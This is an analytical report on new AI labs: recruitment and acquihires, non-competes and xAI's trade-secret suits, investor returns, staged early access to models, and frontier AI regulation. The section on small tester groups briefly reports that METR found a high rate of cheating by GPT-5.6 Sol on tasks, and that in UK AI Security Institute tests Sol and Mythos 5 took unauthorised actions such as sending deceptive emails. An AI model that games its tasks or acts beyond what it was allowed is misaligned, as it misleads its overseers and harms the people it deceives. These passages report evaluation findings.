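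Anandkumar and Jenik's decision is unusually good evidence that money is not always enough to recruit people. Vik Bajaj, who later co-founded Project Prometheus with Jeff Bezos, discussed an offer letter that Reuters has seen. According to the Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, the couple could have received a 35% stake and a combined salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. The letter outlined more than $2 billion in funding. Anandkumar would have sat on the board, been the company's public face and been responsible for its scientific vision. The couple kept working on their own company instead. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026.

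### The flow back to large companies

Founders often end up working for a large lab. Startups.RIP's *Where YC Founders Went Next* lists 105 founders from the Y Combinator start-up programme with links to OpenAI or Anthropic, 70 of them at OpenAI. The list is broad. It includes Sam Altman, whose first start-up, Loopt, dates from 2005, and many of the companies had nothing to do with AI models. Thinking Machines has lost four of its six cofounders, most recently Lilian Weng, who announced her departure in July 2026.

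Meta made the largest effort to bring people into an established company. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Scale lost the trust of some customers, including Google, who did not want to share data with a company that Meta partly owned.

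Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made offers personally, according to OODA Loop. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few people in senior posts could get offers that large, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied receiving a $100 million bonus.

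These statements are compatible if a few people received offers worth that much over several years. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team. It suited Altman to make Meta's recruits look greedy, while Meta had a reason to calm existing staff who earned far less. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

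The first list of recruits, at the end of June, included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who became the division's chief scientist. Most of the others had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross also joined, Gross after leaving SSI. By late August at least two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta for years, left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs.

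Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* counts 68 moves between frontier labs in press reports from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta gained 29 people and lost 18. The count includes only people well known enough to make the news, so it's a poor guide to the thousands of others. These figures suggest that Meta's offers were better at attracting famous researchers than at keeping them.

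### Muse Spark

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the division began. Anyone in a supported country could use the model through Meta's AI app and website, but only selected partners could use the API, in a private preview. Meta did not publish the model's weights, although it had published the weights of its earlier Llama models.

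The release therefore combined two levels of access. Ordinary users could ask the chatbot questions, but developers needed Meta's approval to run thousands of test questions or build a product. A public chatbot is a poor substitute for an API because testing at scale through it is slow and the app may add its own instructions and tools.

Artificial Analysis placed the first Muse Spark a few points behind the leading models. Version 1.2, released in August, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to AINews (2026). That was 13 points above Thinking Machines' Inkling at its July launch and about 7 below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early September, assuming the index changed little over the summer. By October, Meta had resumed publishing weights with Muse Spark Open.

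The new team's model was therefore much closer to the frontier than Llama 4 had been. But Meta also spent heavily on chips and reorganised its research during those months, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the improvement was due to the expensive recruits.

### How an acquihire works

In an acquihire, the buyer hires the staff and licenses the technology without taking on the start-up's debts and lawsuits. The start-up passes some or all of the licence fee to its investors and continues with whoever remains.

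Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, which had raised about $1.5 billion and built a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a licence that let Inflection keep selling the technology to others. Inflection found a new chief executive and turned to business customers.

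Microsoft gained a team experienced in training large models, and the staff who moved got secure jobs and more chips. The press reported that Inflection's investors would receive 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment. Even the lower figure would have required $1.65 billion on the $1.5 billion invested, which was more than the licence fee. Either Inflection still had a lot of money, or those returns did not apply to every investor. Customers and the few remaining staff had the most to lose, because the people who had built the product had left.

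Regulators have since paid more attention to these deals. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger, though it allowed Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

Acquihires matter to neolab investors because they seem to limit losses. Leonis argues that a lab with an excellent team keeps some value even if its research fails, and cites Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. Radical Ventures describes the same reasoning among investors who see top researchers as an "asset class".

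Elsewhere, though, Radical Ventures warns that some of these deals limit what investors receive, that few companies can afford them, and that most of the likely buyers already have a partner. A buyer also doesn't need the investors' permission to make job offers, so if staff are ready to leave, it can hire them one at a time without paying for a licence. The protection is also smaller for a lab that has raised billions, because a licence would have to cost billions to repay its investors.

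Companies that pay to recruit a founder can also lose that person later. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher. Shazeer helped lead Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

### What slows movement down

Unvested shares are the main financial restraint on leaving a large lab. To predict the next neolabs, Leonis suggests asking who is ready to leave a large lab and how much their shares are worth. Vesting is most effective at keeping staff while the shares are rising in value and staff cannot sell them. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth has less reason to stay.

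In Britain, the employment contract can also delay a move. Senior staff often have to give several months' notice, and their employer can pay them to stay at home during it, known as garden leave. A non-compete clause can then stop them from working for a rival for longer still. English courts enforce such a clause only if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some British staff, who remained on its payroll.

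Much of what a researcher knows about training models will be out of date after a year-long noncompete. The delay protects the employer's secrets, but it also makes the researcher less useful to a new lab and may put people off joining DeepMind in London. The British government began consulting in November 2025 on whether to restrict noncompete clauses.

Rose incorporated Ineffable before Silver left DeepMind and became a director. Silver may have been avoiding a conflict with his employer, but this is only an inference from the timing, and neither man seems to have given it as the reason.

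California law voids nearly all employee non-competes. The main exception is for people who sell a business, who can agree not to compete with the buyer. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce a void clause that an employee signed outside California. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore leave one lab on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, but cannot take the old employer's files.

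### xAI's suits over trade secrets

Trade-secret law is the main legal restraint that a Californian lab still has on departing employees. The lab has to show that it kept valuable information secret and that someone took, disclosed or used it improperly. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok. It alleged that he had taken confidential files in July after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI stock, according to Reuters (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing.

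On 2 September, a judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. Because Li was about to start work there, the order was in effect a temporary non-compete, though the court based it on alleged theft rather than on his contract. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer worried that parts of the order might make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

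xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

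When xAI refiled the case, it relied mainly on a talk Li had given during OpenAI's hiring process. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She said that asking candidates about earlier work was routine and did not show that OpenAI had sought anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said Li had never worked there and that it had not acquired any xAI secrets.

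xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees. The separate case against Li was still open when Lin dismissed the one against OpenAI.

Lin's ruling gives labs considerable freedom to recruit from competitors. If interview questions about past work were enough to support a lawsuit, almost any experienced hire would be risky. Had the case continued, xAI would also have faced the difficulty, described in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, of showing that a particular file or method had shaped a finished model. A rival that uses a stolen customer list leaves evidence when it calls the customers, but many different training choices can produce similar model behaviour, and researchers at two labs may have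 the same idea independently.

Companies still sue over employees who leave for rivals. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information from job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in October OpenAI told the court a former employee had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple. Even a suit that fails can worry other employees who are thinking of leaving, and the rival has to spend time and money on its defense.

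### Does a famous team build a good model?

A reasonable argument for backing a famous team is that people who have trained large models before should waste less money on failed experiments. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral all had founders from leading labs and produced decent first models quickly.

But an experienced team has not been enough to reach the frontier. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI also had experienced founders, but their first models were well behind the best available, and SSI has released nothing. DeepSeek, meanwhile, matched Meta's best open model with a team little known outside China.

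These cases suggest that experience makes a lab more likely to produce a competent model, but is a much weaker predictor of whether the model will be among the best. Even the link to competence is uncertain, because famous founders raise more money and can buy more chips, so a good model may be due as much to the budget as to the people. Success rates are also hard to compare, because labs with unknown founders and poor models attract little attention.

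A fair test would compare famous teams with less famous ones that had similar amounts of compute. It would record each lab's founders and budget at the start, then score its first model on the same benchmarks a fixed time later. Nobody could run that test properly today because most of the labs funded since 2025 have not released a model.

What the founders are famous for also matters, because someone who invented an important method may never have managed a long pretraining run, and a good research manager may depend on engineers who stayed at the old lab. An investor would learn more by asking who made which decisions on an earlier model, and how many of those people have joined the new lab, than by looking at the founders' reputations. The team can also change quickly, as xAI's investors found when all eleven of Musk's co-founders left.

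### One success and many failures

Radical Ventures expects that most neolabs will never reach the frontier, but says one that does "may justify the entire portfolio". That depends on the price investors paid and how much more money the lab needs.

Leonis compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is worth $32 billion today, the same as SSI's 2025 valuation, and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. Someone who invests in it today would make about 2.5 times their money. The other is worth $1 billion and needs only $300 million more, so an investor would make about 87 times their money.

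These returns assume that, after later share sales, the first investor keeps 80% of the original ownership percentage in the expensive lab and 87% in the cheap one. The 80% figure is generous, because to raise $15 billion by selling only a fifth of the company, the expensive lab would have to be worth $75 billion after the sale, more than twice its present price. If it had to sell at today's price, the investor would keep 68% and make only 2.1 times the original investment.

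A technical breakthrough might also earn less than investors hope. The venture firm NEA argues that open models have copied every architectural advance of the past three years. A new lab whose research succeeds could therefore have only a short time to profit from it.

The same arithmetic applies to neolab investors as a group. Suppose the investors who put in the $94.3 billion counted by Leonis end up owning a quarter of each of the 119 labs. The labs would need a combined value of about $377 billion for investors to get their money back, and about $1.1 trillion for them to triple it. One company worth as much as Anthropic was in the days after its listing could provide that return even if the others became worthless.

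An individual fund has much worse odds. If only one of the 119 becomes that valuable and a fund picks ten of them at random, it has about an 8% chance of owning the winner. Venture firms believe they can choose better than chance, but the most promising teams attract the most bidders. A fund may therefore have to pay so much for its stake in the likely winner that the gain no longer covers the losses on the other nine.

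## Who gets a first model early, and under what rules

Some new labs have restricted their first models for between eleven days and seventeen months, and others have not restricted them. The table includes both GPT-2 and GPT-3 because OpenAI changed its method between them. Safe Superintelligence has no row because it has released nothing.

| Lab and model | Start | Who got in | How the lab chose them | Length of restriction | Documents | Independent tests meanwhile |
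|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | February 2019 | Four research institutions, for the larger sizes | Individual contracts | 9 months | Paper at launch | Yes, by the partners |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | June 2020 | Approved applicants | Review of intended use | 17 months | Paper before launch | Some, by approved researchers |
| Anthropic, Claude | Late 2022 | A few companies, such as Notion and Quora | Not disclosed | Several months, then access on request | None at first | Stanford tested an Anthropic model, perhaps not this one |
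| Mistral, 7B | September 2023 | Anyone | – | None | Download link, then a paper | Open to anyone |
| xAI, Grok-1 | November 2023 | Some users in the United States | Waitlist | 1 month, then paying subscribers | Company's scores | None known |
| DeepSeek, coding model | November 2023 | Anyone | – | None | Company's scores | Open to anyone |
| Subquadratic, SubQ | May 2026 | Approved applicants | Not disclosed | Unclear | Launch post; report in June | An unnamed party, then a hired tester |
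| Thinking Machines, Inkling | July 2026 | Four safety testers, then anyone | By speciality | Not disclosed | Short model card; safety report 16 days later | Yes, by the four testers |
| Reflection AI, Beam | October 2026 | Selected users | Waitlist, criteria not disclosed | 11 days | Blog post; full report 45 days later | Two outside companies |

The earliest models were restricted the longest. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were more capable than any model the public could use. By the time Inkling and Beam were released, people could already download stronger models, so a long delay would have prevented little harm. Few of these labs published their criteria for choosing early users.

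### What the terms of access reveal

A lab can have several reasons for limiting a release, and it will usually stress the most respectable ones in its announcement. The terms of access are better evidence of its actual reasons, especially the conditions for ending the restriction.

A lab that mainly wants to find faults needs varied users, a way for those users to report problems, and time to fix them. OpenAI required its GPT-2 partners to report every four weeks and waited about three months between releases of successive model sizes. Reflection AI, which had already promised to release Beam's weights, left itself only eleven days to fix problems.

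A lab worried about misuse will check who its users are and monitor what they do. It should also restrict only the dangerous abilities. In June 2026 OpenAI limited all three of its GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, Luna. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz commented that there was no reason to hold Luna back, according to Latent.Space's (2026) collection of reactions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna*.

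A shortage of chips leads to queues and quotas, which should end when more chips arrive. For example, OpenAI offered a faster version of GPT‑5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, to a limited number of customers while it added capacity (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

Labs looking for customers tend to admit well-known companies, give them discounts and ask for testimonials. Anthropic's 2023 launch post quoted several of its early partners. A release aimed at publicity lets a few people post their best results while everyone else waits, as happened with GPT-3 in 2020. Shortly before GPT-5.6 opened to the public, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees.

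### Structured access and the release gradient

The debate over GPT-2 was mostly about what a lab should publish. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this was too narrow. A lab can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy.

Withholding some of the information about a model rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its text, because they worried about offensive answers. The model was unusable without a substitute for that code, but anyone who found one could use it for any purpose. Shevlane puts GPT-2 in the same category, "selective disclosure", because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just propaganda. He treats GPT-3 as an early case of structured access.

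Structured access requires two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may do what with the model. They can be technical, such as a filter on the model's answers, or procedural, such as turning away applicants who want it for medical diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Both kinds are much easier to enforce while the model stays on the lab's computers.

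Critics object that this concentrates power in the lab. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules, as they do for selling alcohol to young people. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume. Someone who downloads it can use it freely but has no say over how others use it. Publication may also mainly benefit people who already have power, just as handcuffs are most useful to police officers because the law lets them make arrests.

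The first reply works only if people can see and challenge the government's rules. The second reply doesn't account for the independence from a supplier that open weights give Mistral's customers.

Shevlane concedes that a small lab may not be able to afford the necessary infrastructure. He suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets which abilities. The lab would then no longer choose its own early users.

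Solaiman places forms of access on a scale from fully closed to fully open and treats vetting users as a separate choice. A lab can vet the users of a chatbot, an API or a download. Even with a hosted model, approved users can share passwords or screens with people the lab hasn't approved. Solaiman also distinguishes the model from the documents that help outsiders judge its risks and from the material they would need to build a copy.

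Releasing a model more openly lets more people examine it and reduces the power of a few rich companies, but makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman found that language model releases from 2018 to 2022 became more closed after GPT-2, especially for the most powerful models from large companies.

A single scale is less helpful when access to a model and information about it do not go together. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card in April 2026 for Mythos Preview, which it was not selling to the public. xAI had done roughly the opposite, selling Grok 4 for six weeks without a model card. Solaiman acknowledges that the scale omits some detail.

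### What a small group of testers can find

Suppose a fault appears with probability p each time someone uses a model. The chance that n independent uses all miss it is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the fault appears once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 uses have a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%, chance of missing it.

| Number of uses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000,000 fault |
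|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 260,000 | Almost zero | 77% |
| 3,000,000 | Almost zero | 5% |

If a fault has probability p of occurring in each use, it takes about 3 ÷ p uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would appear about 1,000 times a day in a public service with ten million daily uses.

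Twenty organisations, each using a model 1,000 times a day, would reach the 260,000 uses in the table in 13 days. So a fairly small group can find moderately rare faults if it uses the model heavily.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes testers will notice every fault. If they notice only one in five, the chance of missing the 1-in-10,000 fault over 10,000 uses rises from 37% to 82%. Users may overlook a subtle security hole in a program that otherwise works, and customers who hope to keep their early access may not report every fault they notice.

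The formula also assumes that testers use the model the way the public will. Twenty software companies could run millions of coding tasks without learning how the model responds to a suicidal teenager.

A friendly group is better at finding safeguards that block legitimate work. If a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 200, a group that makes 1,000 such requests will have about five blocked. OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 preview was partly meant to show whether people could still do normal work with its safeguards on.

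Specialists searching for a fault can find it with far fewer uses. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, including its unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards. Shevlane had proposed similarly deep access for trusted researchers. According to Latent.Space, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled human 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

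The UK AI Security Institute also found a problem that ordinary users might not have seen. In July, it gave Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access and turned off key safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

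### How early access changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it. According to Willison (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

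The terms fit the stated purpose fairly well. Partners used the model to defend their systems, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. But free credits also attract customers, and some partners were already Anthropic's investors or suppliers. The security and commercial motives are hard to separate because companies that run much of the world's software are also valuable customers.

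Anthropic has since created standing programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the general public can use with safeguards that block or limit risky work. This is close to what Shevlane proposed, since most users get the model's general abilities and only vetted users get the dangerous ones. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

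The US government became directly involved in June, when President Trump ordered officials to design a framework for labs to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. But on 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Kahn (2026) reported that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

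OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, but on 26 June it announced a limited preview at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved and that OpenAI did not name them. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) called the preview the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

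The preview lasted 13 days. GPT-5.6 Sol opened to the public on 9 July after the administration approved a broad release, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had a strong reason to agree because the government had just forced a competitor's two best models offline.

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies three days later. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, even the lab's own employees would have limited access to the model.

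The framework exempts open-weight models, so it does not call for Reflection AI or Thinking Machines to submit theirs. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Officials were negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

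Supporters of the exemption argue that one process cannot suit both kinds of model. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) predicted that treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argued more broadly that open-weight models spread AI through the economy and give Americans more control over the technology they use.

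Testing before release is more important when anyone can download a model, because a government cannot then approve users one by one. The exemption may not help every open-weight lab. Some people told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if those models seemed to have government approval.

### Should a government choose the first users?

Officials may know about threats they cannot discuss with a lab, and they can check a proposed customer against intelligence that no company has. They also have less reason than the lab to favour a large customer over a safe one. If the same rules applied to every leading lab, none would lose its lead by waiting, the difficulty Anthropic faced when it held back Claude in 2022. For GPT-5.6, the delay was less than two weeks.

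OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It also reduces the number of outsiders who can look for faults. Shortly before the public launch, Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he had "lost access to 5.6", so the restriction may have removed some earlier testers.

The more serious objection is that nobody outside the process could see the rules. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A company the government turned down had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. Officials could favour their friends or punish a lab that had criticised them, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

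Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the framework in preview, which smaller and open-source developers mostly missed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and does not seem to have come out since.

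Governments have a stronger case for testing models than for choosing their first customers. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such tests can reveal dangers without officials deciding which bank gets a model first. If officials do choose early users, they could answer most of the objections by publishing their criteria, setting a time limit and allowing appeals. The test details could still be classified.

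### The laws that reach a new lab

The federal framework is voluntary, but some state and European laws are binding. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York opened a registration portal for its RAISE Act on 10 November, and covered developers must register by 1 January 2027. Illinois's law also starts in 2027.

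The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The table compares the main thresholds and applies them to Reflection AI, which has raised about $4.6 billion.

| Rule | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties | Does it cover Reflection AI and Beam? |
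|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | No minimum | A report with each new frontier model; reports of serious incidents; protection for whistleblowers | No |
| California, large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million | Also a published safety framework | No |
| New York | As in California | More than $500 million | Registration; a safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
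| EU, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP, as a guideline | No minimum | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Yes, with exemptions for open models |
| EU, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No minimum | Also notice to the Commission, safety tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Probably just below |

The information on state thresholds and duties comes mainly from the Center for Data Innovation, ZwillGen and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

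Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Its reinforcement learning took more chip-hours than pretraining, and both count towards the thresholds. If each chip-hour did the same amount of work, Beam's total would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close enough to the EU's higher threshold that a better estimate could put it above or below.

If Reflection's next model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, California would require the company to report on the model and on serious incidents. California would not require a safety framework, and New York's law would not apply, because both rules have a revenue threshold of $500 million and money from investors does not count as revenue. FutureSearch forecasts revenue of $35 million for the end of 2027. The EU would apply its full set of duties if the company offered the model there.

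The revenue threshold is meant to spare smaller companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That makes sense for a university spin-off with a few staff, but less for a lab that rents chips for $150 million a month. A threshold based on spending would fit such labs better. New York's law originally included a $100 million minimum for a model's compute cost, but the state dropped it in March 2026 and adopted California's language.

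Under California's law, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a lab can run such a test before publishing its report. If a preview is mainly for customers to use the model in their work, the lab would have to publish the report when the preview starts.

Anthropic has proposed lowering California's compute threshold tenfold, which would match the higher of the EU's two thresholds. Inkling, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then count as a frontier model, and Thinking Machines would have to report any similar new model to California, whatever the company's revenue.
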